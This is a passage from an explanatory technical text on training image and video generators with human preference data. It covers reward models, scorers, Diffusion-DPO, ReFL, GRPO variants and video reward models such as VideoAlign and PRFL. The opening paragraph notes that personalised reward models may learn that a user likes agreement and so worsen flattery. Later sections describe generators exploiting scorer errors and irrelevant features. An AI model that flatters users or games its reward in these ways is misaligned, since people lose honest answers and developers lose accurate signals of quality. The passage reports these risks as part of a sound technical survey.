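Training a separate model for each group requires more labels. If accuracy changes with the amount of data at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, dividing a dataset equally among ten groups would lower each model's accuracy by three to four points, so the split is worthwhile only if fitting each group separately raises accuracy by more than that. Personalised models reduce this loss by sharing most of what they learn across people. They may also make flattery worse, since a model of one person's preferences can learn that the person likes agreement.

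Liu and colleagues think the main challenge is choosing a target. A developer could aim for the average preference, a particular group's, each individual's, or a compromise that no group strongly dislikes. More labels would help estimate any of these, but wouldn't show which one to choose.

### The case for a single score

Many developers still use a single score, which is often good enough for predicting choices. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, the best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. For two evenly matched models, the smaller loss is equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the win rate.

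In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the same starting model and data to train a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model that reads both outputs. They then measured how often each picked the better response on a standard test.

| Starting model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
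|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | One score per output | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Both outputs together | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | One score per output | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both outputs together | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The preference model was clearly better only at reasoning (mathematics and code). Cycles can't explain that gain, because correct answers beat incorrect ones whatever people's tastes are. Seeing two solutions side by side probably makes an error easier to find. On chat, where tastes should matter most, the two types of model were about equal.

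Bradley–Terry models predict only about 70% of choices. Ye and colleagues also suggest that this is because human preferences are too complicated for these models, but annotators agree with each other at about the same rate, so most of the errors could just as well come from noise.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a practical compromise that keeps a single score and treats cycles as local problems in the data. Its developers collect more labels where the score fits badly and rely on curation to remove the remaining inconsistencies, but curation can also remove real differences of opinion.

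Good overall accuracy doesn't show that a single score is fair to everyone. In the example of short and long answers, the reward model predicts the pooled votes perfectly, but the policy trained on it still fails 40% of users. If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can check for this problem by measuring the reward model's accuracy separately for each group of annotators.

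## How is an image generator trained on comparisons?

Image generators learn from the same kind of preference pair as language models, except that the two outputs are pictures. The method of collecting labels carries over easily, but the training doesn't, because PPO and DPO both use the probability that the model gives to an output, which most image generators can't calculate.

### From noise to a picture

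Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, software takes a picture x₀, usually compressed into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 of the picture and 0.6 of the noise. The network receives the mixture, the prompt and t, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise.

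To make a picture, the system starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the sampler removes part of it. This typically takes 20 to 50 steps. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from the noise to the picture and the sampler moves along it in small steps.

A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of half-finished ones, and the picture's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences, which nobody can compute. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers can't simply reuse the reinforcement learning that works for language models.

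The probability of a particular sequence is easy to compute, because each step draws the next latent from a bell curve around the network's prediction. But training on whole sequences requires keeping the calculations for every step in memory. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed at about 6 GB per step, even when training only a small set of added weights, and more than 100 GB for a whole sequence.

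### Who compares the pictures

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is an automatic metric for image generation, as ROUGE is for summarization. It measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, and does not take the prompts into account. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people compare pictures from nine models. The models people liked best tended to have the worst FID, and the correlation between the FID and human rankings was −0.90.

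For *ImageReward*, annotators from a data company rated pictures on their match to the prompt, realism and harmlessness, then ranked four to nine pictures for each prompt. In two months, they produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Annotators agreed with each other on 65% of pairs, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's contractors. Under the simple assumptions used earlier for text, 65% agreement means that about 22% of the labels are wrong.

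Those annotators judged pictures made from prompts that other people had written. Kirstain and colleagues instead built a public web app where people generate pictures for themselves. A user writes a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The app keeps the winner, like the champion in a dueling bandit, replaces the loser with a new picture, and asks again. In a pilot, this format kept users more engaged and produced more agreement than showing four pictures or forbidding ties. To keep out careless or dishonest labels, the app required a Google or Discord account, and its developers banned people who judged implausibly fast.

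The version of Pick-a-Pic used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. A larger second version has 851,293 pairs, not counting ties, which were about 12% of the full set. The dataset records which user made each choice, so researchers can also study individual taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most pairs and tests it on 50 held-out choices from that user.

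Users of an app compare images for some prompts far more often than for others. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that prompts appearing more than 50 times in Pick-a-Pic make up under 5% of the distinct prompts but 35% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues reduce the effect by giving less weight to examples with common prompts.

Wu and colleagues' first dataset contained 25,000 choices by users of the chat service Discord. For their second, HPD v2, they hired 50 labellers and seven people to check the work. HPD v2 has 798,090 comparisons and includes images from nine generators as well as real photographs. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite most of the prompts, because people who use image generators fill their prompts with style words. About 15% of the prompts in the source collection included the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski, and some combined contradictory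 styles, such as a hyperrealistic Renaissance oil painting.

How often annotators agreed in HPD v2 depended heavily on which models generated the images. They agreed on 93% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but on only 65% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The overall agreement of 78% therefore reflects the mix of models as much as the care of the annotators.

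*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes HPDv3, the third and largest dataset in this series. Its 1.17 million comparisons include choices by Midjourney users and comparisons with high-quality photographs. Annotators had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs before they could start. Nine to 19 annotators judged each pair outside the Midjourney data, and the researchers trained only on pairs where the confidence in the majority's choice exceeded 95%. This filter removes careless labels, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ.

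### Scorers and their accuracy

Image-generation researchers often call a reward model a scorer, and use it to train generators and to rank them. PickScore, the scorer from Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2 adapt CLIP, a network that measures how well a text and a picture match by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. ImageReward adapts BLIP, another network trained on pictures with text. Training on preference pairs uses the Bradley–Terry loss, as it does for text. When two pictures tie, PickScore is trained to give each a probability of one half.

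Ma and colleagues compared how often the main scorers predict human choices on four test sets:

| Scorer | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

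A scorer's accuracy depends a lot on whose choices it predicts. PickScore is nine points more accurate than ImageReward on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, but less accurate on those of ImageReward's annotators. The HPD v2 test looks easy mainly because it contains many lopsided pairs.

PickScore scores 70.5%, above the 68.0% Kirstain and colleagues report for human experts. Random guessing gets 56.8% on this test because ties earn half a point. But the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues and had only the prompt to guide them, while the users knew what picture they had hoped for. HPS v2 scores 83.3% on the HPD v2 test, where one annotator agrees with another 78.1% of the time and with the average of several annotators 85.0% of the time.

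Scorers have improved slowly with more labels. Increasing ImageReward's training set from 1,000 prompts to 8,000 raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 65.1%. Starting from a better network has helped more. HPSv3, which builds on a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2-VL that takes both pictures and text as input, scored 13 points higher on the HPDv3 test than a CLIP model trained on the same data. HPSv3 also predicts a range of scores for each picture instead of a single number, which added less than a point on that test and two points on Pick-a-Pic.

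A scorer's errors on individual pairs of images partly cancel out when it ranks whole generators. HPSv3's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.94, compared with 0.87 for HPS v2 and 0.30 for CLIP.

Developers can use a scorer to get better pictures without training the generator. Kirstain and colleagues generated a set of pictures for each prompt, varying the starting noise and the wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. People preferred it to the model's ordinary output 71% of the time. But this method requires generating many pictures for each one shown to a user, so developers would rather train the generator to produce a good one at the first attempt.

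### Diffusion-DPO: errors in place of probabilities

Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023. It keeps DPO's loss, derived for text in an earlier section, but needs a substitute for log(π/π_ref), the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference model's. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method obtains this substitute.

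The method first applies the reward to the whole sequence of steps from noise to picture. The log ratio for a sequence is the sum of the log ratios for its steps, so the method doesn't need the intractable total over all possible sequences. It still needs an average over the sequences by which the policy might have reached the finished picture. Those sequences are hard to sample, so the method approximates them by adding noise to the finished picture, as in ordinary diffusion training.

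Each step draws from a bell curve, and the log-probability under a bell curve falls with the squared distance from its centre. The log ratio for a step therefore becomes a difference between two squared errors, the reference model's and the policy's:

gain(x) = ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

Here ε is the noise that the software added, ε_ref is the reference model's prediction of it and ε_θ is the policy's. The gain is positive if the policy predicts the noise on this picture better than the reference model does. Finally, training picks one step at random and multiplies by the number of steps, which avoids calculating the sum. The loss for a pair is

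loss = −log σ( w · (gain(winner) − gain(loser)) )

The overall weight w combines β, the number of steps and an adjustment for the noise level.

Suppose w is 2,000, and the errors are averages over all the numbers in the latent. The policy's error on the winner is 0.0003 lower than the reference model's, and its error on the loser is 0.0002 higher. The margin is 2,000 × (0.0003 + 0.0002) = 1, so the policy implies a 73% chance that a person prefers the winner, and the loss is 0.31. If the reference model's error on the winner is 0.1, the policy's is only 0.3% lower. Such small changes in the predictions are enough because they add up over thousands of numbers and dozens of steps.

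A training step needs four noise predictions, two from each model, and no new pictures. Diffusion-DPO can therefore learn from any existing collection of pairs, including pictures that another generator made. It also shares DPO's weakness that the margin can stay the same even if the policy gets worse at making both pictures. For example, the margin would still be 1 if the winner's error had risen by 0.0001 and the loser's by 0.0006.

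A further problem, specific to pictures, is that Diffusion-DPO spreads credit evenly over everything in the winning picture. If the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest and one picture wins because the number is legible, the background, pose and lighting get as much credit as the number. Diffusion-DPO also spreads credit evenly over every generation step, although the layout forms early and small details such as digits form late.

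*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights the loss to reduce this waste. It adds the same noise to both pictures and measures where, and at which steps, the reference model's errors on the two differ most. It then uses the model's attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the picture, to give more weight to differences in what the prompt mentions. Training still favours the picture labelled as better, but the weights change how much each part of it counts.

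In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, people chose ToPO's pictures over Diffusion-DPO's 63% of the time, with ties allowed. Both methods started from SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. ToPO won 66% of the time against the original SDXL. The two win rates are close, which suggests that Diffusion-DPO improved only modestly on the original.

The evidence that the weights are in the right places is weaker. The generated pictures had a PickScore of 21.54 with the original weights, 21.38 when the researchers shuffled the weights at random, and 21.24 with uniform weights. The shuffled weights thus kept about half of the improvement over uniform weights, though each figure comes from a single training run.

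### Treating every step as a choice

Yang and colleagues' D3PO (direct preference for denoising diffusion policy optimisation) avoids the memory problem in a different way. People compare the finished pictures, but the method treats each denoising step as a separate decision and assumes that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the corresponding step towards the other. It can then apply the DPO loss to one step at a time, so it doesn't have to keep the whole sequence in memory.

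The assumption is crude, since a picture can lose because of one deformed finger that appeared near the end. It works on average if good steps are more common in generating winning pictures than losing ones. The same assumption underlies game-playing programs that credit every move in a game they won.

D3PO needs the intermediate steps of each picture, so it can't use an old dataset of finished pictures. Yang and colleagues collected choices from people during training instead. To improve the match between pictures and prompts, the model generated two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts in every round, 16 people supplied the choices, and this continued for ten rounds. Five other people then chose the best match among pictures from four models for 300 prompts:

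| Model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning weighted by a reward | 18.7% |
| No fine-tuning | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred pictures | 11.0% |

Fine-tuning on only the preferred images did no better than leaving the model unchanged, so the model evidently learned something from the rejected ones. In other experiments, the researchers marked individual images as normal or deformed, and training raised the share of normal hands for the prompt "1 hand". D3PO didn't require a scorer to detect deformed hands, and nobody had a reliable one.

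### Sending the score back through the picture

Unlike sampled words, the numbers in a picture vary smoothly with the generator's weights. If the scorer is a neural network, software can use backpropagation, the standard calculation for training neural networks, to trace the score back through the picture to the generator's weights and find which change to each weight would raise the score.

Backpropagating through all the steps would again take too much memory. Reward feedback learning, or ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, backpropagates through only one. The generator starts from noise and runs most of its 40 steps without storing anything. At a random point in the last ten, the software stops and calculates what the finished picture would look like if the current noise prediction were exactly right:

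x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is the mixing formula solved for the picture. ImageReward scores the estimate, and training adjusts the weights through that single step.

The stopping point comes late because early estimates are too blurred to judge. ImageReward gave every picture a low score for the first 15 steps, and its scores separated good pictures from bad only after about 30. The stopping point is random because always using the last step made training unstable and the pictures poor. To slow overfitting, Xu, Liu and colleagues gave the reward a small weight and mixed in ordinary diffusion training on captioned pictures, much as InstructGPT's developers mixed in pretraining.

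People preferred ReFL's pictures to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 59% of the time. Fine-tuning on data filtered by the same scorer had a 55% win rate against the original. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on its own highest-scoring pictures. Its win rate fell from 50% after one round to 31% after two and 21% after three. ReFL's developers ran these rival methods themselves, and better settings for those methods might have narrowed the difference.

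Once the scorer is trained, ReFL uses no further human judgments. It updates the generator to raise the score, even where the scorer is wrong. A later section covers what happens when a generator exploits the scorer's mistakes.

### Adding randomness to the sampler

In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO extended GRPO, a reinforcement learning method common for language models, to image generators. The method scores each picture relative to a group of pictures generated for the same prompt, then adjusts the probabilities of the denoising steps that produced them.

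Flow-matching models are hard to train with policy gradients because their usual sampler is deterministic once it has drawn the starting noise. A policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of what the model did, and a step that was certain has no useful probability to adjust. *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that both methods solve this by replacing the deterministic equation for the sampler's path with one that adds fresh noise at each step.

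Suppose that at one step the deterministic sampler would move one number in the latent from 0.50 to 0.42. The random version draws from a bell curve centred near 0.42 and might land on 0.46. The update then shifts the centre of the curve towards 0.46 if the finished picture scores above the group's average, and away from 0.46 if it scores below. The added noise also allows the same starting point to produce different pictures, which can then be compared.

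The score can come from any source, since no gradient has to pass through it. A program could count the objects in the picture or read the text on a sign, or a person could pick the best picture in the group. ReFL can't use such feedback directly because it needs a gradient from the score.

Group-relative methods learn more slowly because a score shows only whether a picture was better or worse than others in its group, while a gradient shows how to change every part of it. Gong and colleagues report that these methods often converge more slowly than methods that backpropagate a reward, though they were proposing a backpropagation method themselves.

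| Method | What it learns from | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Existing pairs of finished pictures | Four noise predictions per pair | Can make the winner worse too |
| D3PO | New pairs, with their steps saved | New pictures and labels in every round | Credits every step of the winner |
| ReFL | A scorer that allows backpropagation | Generating most of each picture, plus the scorer's memory | Overfits quickly to the scorer |
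| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Any score | A group of pictures per prompt | Slower convergence |

The published win rates don't show which method makes the best pictures, because the researchers started from different generators and asked people different questions. Developers usually choose a method based on what they already have. Diffusion-DPO suits a team with a large set of labelled pairs and little computing power. The other methods become more attractive when a team has a reliable scorer or people to label new pictures.

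### Best and worst by several criteria

ByteDance used a method related to ReFL to train Seedream 3.0 Fill, an image-editing model that Gong and colleagues describe in *OneReward*. The user marks a region of a picture, and the model fills it, removes an object from it or writes text in it. The model can also extend a picture beyond its edges.

A single overall preference label works badly for a model that handles so many tasks. One picture may have better colours than another but a distorted structure, so neither is clearly better, which is why Gong and colleagues decided against DPO. The tasks can even conflict, since adding a well-drawn new object is right when the user asked to fill a region but wrong when they asked to remove something.

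ByteDance therefore collected labels separately for each criterion. Annotators saw several images generated from the same prompt and picked the best and the worst on each criterion, such as structure or consistency with the surroundings. They skipped a criterion if the images hardly differed on it. To make sure the images differed, the researchers varied the number of denoising steps, the strength of the prompt's influence and the amount of starting noise.

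These labels were used to train a single judge, a model that reads both text and pictures. Given the task and the criterion, the judge answers whether one picture is better than another. During training, the current policy makes one picture and the frozen reference model makes another. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "Yes", and it is backpropagated through a random late step in generating the policy's picture, as in ReFL. ByteDance applied this directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning for the separate tasks.

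Gong and colleagues report that the resulting model outperformed Adobe Photoshop, Ideogram and FLUX Fill Pro on several measures of quality in ByteDance's own comparison. Training against a fixed opponent can also produce a policy that does badly against other opponents, as Munos and colleagues found with text.

### Self-play between generators

Hu and colleagues applied the idea of Nash learning, in which a policy trains against a rival, to diffusion models in May 2026. Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization, generates new pairs from the current policy and changes the standard by which Diffusion-DPO measures progress. Diffusion-DPO compares the policy's error with the reference model's. The new method compares it with a blend:

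γ · (reference model's error) + (1 − γ) · (previous policy's error)

Suppose the error on a winning picture is 0.1000 for the reference model, 0.0996 for the previous version of the policy and 0.0995 for the current one. With γ at 1, the gain is measured against the reference model alone and is 0.0005, most of which the previous version had already achieved. With γ at 0, the gain is measured against the previous version alone and is only 0.0001, so the policy has to keep improving to reduce the loss. But then nothing keeps the policy close to the reference model. With γ at 0.5, the gain is 0.0003.

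One half gave the best results on three of the five scorers in the tests. For each training prompt, the policy made eight pictures, and five scorers, including PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward, each ranked them. The picture with the best average rank became the winner and the one with the worst became the loser. These are the average win rates against the original SDXL, according to the same five scorers:

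| Test prompts | Diffusion-DPO on new pairs | Diffusion Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| PartiPrompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| HPS v2 | 75.2% | 77.3% |

No people took part, and the scorers used to label the training pairs were also used to evaluate the results, so the gains show that the method raises those scores but don't show that people would like the pictures more. On PartiPrompts, CLIP, which measures only how well a picture matches its prompt, scored the trained model's picture higher just 46% of the time. The improvement there was in how the pictures looked, and they may have followed the prompts slightly less closely.

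The experiment also can't test the main argument for Nash learning, which is that preferences may form cycles. An average rank gives each of the eight pictures a single number, so the preferences among them can't form a cycle, even if a majority vote of the five scorers would have produced one. The method's advantage probably comes from the moving standard instead.

### Searching for one person's picture

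Choosing which pictures to compare is a bandit problem, as it is for text. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, combines existing comparisons, which may come from poor raters, with new ones selected by an algorithm called posterior sampling for preference learning. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward models. It builds on top-two Thompson sampling, which considers both the option that currently looks best and a plausible rival.

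The guarantee covers simple regret, which measures only how far the final policy falls short of the best one. This is the right measure for a developer who pays annotators. A practical approximation of the algorithm beat earlier methods on image-generation benchmarks and in simulations.

The case closest to the classic dueling bandit is a single user with a particular picture in mind. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone trying to recreate the street where she grew up. After several prompts the picture is close and she can't bring it any closer with words, but she can still tell which of two versions looks more like the street.

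Their system, MultiBO, shows her several variations in each round, and she picks the one or more that come closest. For a single pick, the model of her choice is

P(she picks picture i) = e^(f_i) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

where f is her unknown satisfaction with each picture and K is the number shown. With two pictures, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A choice between two can supply at most one bit of information, while a choice among eight can supply three, so the search needs fewer rounds.

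The system varies the pictures by changing a few settings that distort the generator's internal features partway through denoising. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how satisfied the user would be with each combination of settings and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system uses both to propose the next set of pictures. There must be few settings because a person will answer only about 50 questions, far too few to search through millions of pixels.

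In the tests, people steered the generator towards a target picture, and 30 volunteers judged which method's final picture was closest to it. MultiBO did better than five other methods, some of which relied on scorers trained on other people's choices. MultiBO doesn't change the generator's weights, so the next user, or the same user with a different picture in mind, has to start the search again.

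## What does training a video generator on comparisons add?

Most video generators use the same diffusion and flow-matching methods as image generators, so developers can train them on preferences in much the same ways. But clips take a lot of compute to generate and a long time to judge, and one clip in a pair can have better motion while the other looks better. Some teams therefore replace comparisons with pass/fail labels on single clips, or score clips long before they are fully generated.

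### What a labelled clip costs

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, collected labels on how naturally people move in generated clips. They generated the clips with Wan2.1, an open 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which took about 30 minutes on one GPU to make a 720p clip. They made one clip for each of about 31,000 prompts, which took roughly 15,500 GPU-hours, and had annotators rate each clip. An ordinary preference pair needs a second clip for the same prompt, which would have doubled the GPU time.

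Judging videos also takes longer than judging images. An annotator can compare two pictures at a glance, but two five-second clips take ten seconds to play in turn, and a hand that deforms for half a second is easy to miss on first viewing. Generating the clips still probably costs more than having people judge them. Playing 100,000 such pairs once takes about 280 hours, while generating them at Wan2.1's speed takes 100,000 GPU-hours. Even if annotators spent ten times as long on each pair, they would need only about 2,800 hours.

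### One pair, several verdicts

A single label can't record that one clip moved better and the other looked better, the same problem that led ByteDance to label pictures by criterion. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (January 2025), Jie Liu and colleagues therefore collected about 182,000 comparisons with separate verdicts on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Their reward model, which later papers call VideoAlign, is a vision-language model (one that takes both text and pictures as input). It has a special token for each quality, so it gives every clip three scores.

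Annotators could also call a tie, and VideoAlign learns from ties instead of discarding them. The usual way to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model is to make winning harder by a factor θ, which is greater than 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + θ · e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(B beats A) has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When θ is 2 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie each have a probability of one third. If A's score is 1 higher, A wins 58% of the time, B wins 15% and they tie 27%. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas the ordinary model can only push them apart.

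Jie Liu and colleagues then compared ways of training a generator. Their method, Flow-DPO, adapts Diffusion-DPO to flow matching by using errors in the predicted direction of travel instead of the predicted noise. It did better than both supervised fine-tuning and reward-weighted regression, which fine-tunes on existing clips and gives more weight to those with high scores. Mi and colleagues also found little benefit from reward-weighted regression. When they used VideoAlign's motion score for the weights, the model averaged 84.2 on a set of automatic tests, compared with 84.8 for fine-tuning without weights.

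### Seedance 1.0

*Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance used preferences to train a commercial video generator. The prompts came from training data and users, and the clips came from several stages of the model's own training and from other sources. According to the report, this mixture made the reward models more general and raised the level of quality they could recognise.

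Annotators picked the best and worst clips on one quality at a time, and the best clip had to be at least as good as the worst on every other quality. This rule gives clean labels but excludes pairs in which one clip moves better and the other looks better, so the labels don't show how much visual quality people would give up for better motion.

ByteDance trained three reward models. The foundational model, a vision-language model, checks whether the clip matches the prompt and whether objects keep their structure. The motion model discourages visual glitches and rewards larger, livelier movement. The aesthetic model scores only keyframes, a few stills taken from the clip, because ByteDance thinks they show most of a video's beauty. Stills don't show flicker or jerky movement, so the aesthetic model has to be used with the motion model.

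ByteDance then trained the generator by directly optimizing a weighted combination of the three scores, much as ReFL does for images. Someone has to choose the weights, because each reward model learned its own scale from its own labels, and a point of motion isn't directly comparable to a point of beauty.

ByteDance reports that this method was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO and GRPO, but gives no figures for the comparison. It alternated between training the generator and training the reward models over several rounds, and found this more stable than updating the reward models continuously.

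ByteDance also used preferences to train other parts of Seedance. The system first generates a 480p clip, and a second model, the refiner, enlarges it to 720p or 1080p. ByteDance sped up the refiner by making it work in fewer steps, then trained it on reward scores. It also used human preference data when it compressed the main generator into a faster version. To train the language model that rewrites users' prompts into detailed descriptions, it used ordinary DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

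All the reward curves in the report rise steadily during training, as expected when training maximises those rewards. The report doesn't give a win rate for the model after preference training against the same model before it. The strongest outside evidence is the finished model's ranking at Artificial Analysis, a site where the public votes between clips. On 10 June 2025, Seedance 1.0 led both of the site's video rankings, 61 points ahead of Google's Veo 3 at making video from text and 125 points ahead at animating a picture. Those leads correspond to winning about 59% and 67% of votes. Better data, a new architecture and supervised fine-tuning also contributed, so we can't tell from the rankings how much the preferences added.

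### Pass or fail instead of better or worse

For some qualities of video, people may judge more consistently when they rate single clips than when they compare them, the reverse of what usually happens with text and pictures. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had five annotators label the same material both ways, comparing two clips for the same prompt and judging single clips as pass or fail on a specific criterion, such as whether bodies kept their shape. Annotators agreed on 77% of the pass/fail labels and 55% of the comparisons.

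Those percentages exaggerate the difference. The paper also reports Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, as 0.49 for pass/fail and 0.35 for comparisons. Together, the kappas and percentages imply that chance would produce about 55% agreement on pass/fail and 30% on comparisons, which suggests that annotators comparing clips could also choose a tie. Agreement on pass/fail is still higher after correcting for chance, but by less than the 22 points between the raw percentages.

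The criteria probably explain much of the result. Whether a person has three arms is close to a matter of fact, and an annotator can decide it without a scale or a second clip. But an annotator comparing two clips that both contain a deformed person has to decide which deformity is worse. Pass/fail labels would probably work less well for beauty, which has no obvious boundary between passing and failing.

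Lian and colleagues turned the labels back into preference pairs by matching clips that passed with clips that failed, even across different prompts. This method can use prompts with only one clip, and it produced reward models as accurate as those trained on pairs from the same prompt. Pairing clips across prompts also puts all the scores on one scale, which pairing them within a single prompt can't do.

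### Flattening the scores of good clips

A reward model trained only to compare passing clips with failing ones learns to separate the two groups, but this training doesn't constrain how it scores passing clips relative to each other. If the model rewards some irrelevant feature, it can score one good clip far above others that are just as good. A generator trained on those scores will then learn to produce the feature.

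To see the effect, suppose GRPO generates four clips for a prompt. Three are equally good, but one of those has the irrelevant feature. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

| Clip | Score | Training signal | Flattened score | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with the feature | 9 | +1.41 | 5.2 | +0.65 |
| Good | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.54 |
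| Good | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.54 |
| Bad | 1 | −1.41 | 1 | −1.73 |

When trained on the original scores, the generator learns nothing from two of the good clips and a lot from the irrelevant feature. Flattening the scores makes it learn mainly to avoid the bad clip.

Lian and colleagues even out the scores of passing clips by adding pairs of them labelled as ties. For these pairs, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The training set had 350,000 pairs with one passing and one failing clip, and 150,000 pairs with two passing clips. The researchers left out pairs with two failing clips because one may be much worse than the other.

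They tested three versions by training HunyuanVideo, an open generator from Tencent, with each reward model:

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity after training | VideoAlign motion score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus ties between passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus ties between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |

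Human fidelity, an automatic score for the consistency of bodies, clothes and identity, was 0.843 before training. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy but produced different generators. Another version, with an extra penalty that pushed the scores towards a plain pass or fail, had an accuracy of 78.3% but left the motion score at only 0.12. Accuracy would therefore have given a developer little reason to choose the reward model that worked best. No people judged the resulting clips, so the evidence that the flattened scores reduce the exploitation of errors comes from other automatic scores.

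The reward model had a harder time learning to judge whether a clip matches its prompt. Its accuracy was about 79% on clips from generators in its training data, but only 60% on clips from newer generators such as Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. For physics and deformity, its accuracy was about 80% on both groups of clips.

### Scoring a clip while it is still noise

Tracing a score back into the generator, as ReFL does, takes much more memory for video than for images. Video generators, like image generators, work on a compressed latent. In Seedance 1.0, the latent has one sixty-fourth as many values as the clip's pixels. Most reward models take pixels, so a decoder has to turn the latent back into frames, and training must trace the score back through the decoder for every frame. An 81-frame clip at 720p contains about 224 million pixel values, and Mi and colleagues ran out of memory when they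 tried this on all 81 frames. An existing workaround decodes only the first frame, which can't show motion.

Pixel scoring also comes late in the process, because early estimates are as hard to judge for clips as for pictures. When Mi and colleagues gave VideoAlign estimates from different steps, its motion scores varied widely. Developers therefore train only the last steps, although the layout and movement form earlier.

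Their alternative, Process Reward Feedback Learning (PRFL), builds the reward model from the video generator itself, which can already process latents with any amount of noise because it is trained to remove noise. Mi and colleagues took the first eight of Wan2.1's 40 blocks of layers and added a small network that outputs one score. To train the model, they mixed a labelled clip's latent with a random amount of noise and had the model predict whether annotators had called the finished clip good or bad.

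Like ReFL, PRFL adjusts the generator through one randomly chosen step, but PRFL can choose that step from anywhere in the process, so every stage of generation gets some training. The reward model scores the resulting noisy latent. Between these updates, the generator also trains on real videos, much as ReFL mixes in captioned pictures.

| Method | Frames scored | Memory | Time per training step |
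|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | All 81 | Ran out | – |
| Pixels | First only | 55 GB | 72 s |
| PRFL | All 81 | 67 GB | 51 s |

PRFL is 1.4 times as fast as the first-frame method but uses more memory. It saves memory only compared with decoding the whole clip.

The reward model correctly classified 84% of test clips on average, compared with 79% for VideoAlign, which hadn't trained on these labels. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had dropped every clip that annotators found partly acceptable or that passed on physics but failed on deformity. Accuracy was still 83% in the noisiest fifth of the process, where little of the clip is visible, possibly because some prompts are harder than others. Each prompt had only one clip, so a model could do well by recognising the prompts that tend to go wrong, which wouldn't help the generator make a better clip.

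The generator did improve, though. Thirty professionals compared clips for 25 prompts and favoured PRFL over supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and the first-frame method. The first-frame method used PickScore, a reward model for still pictures, so this result doesn't show that pixels are worse than latents when both methods use the whole clip.

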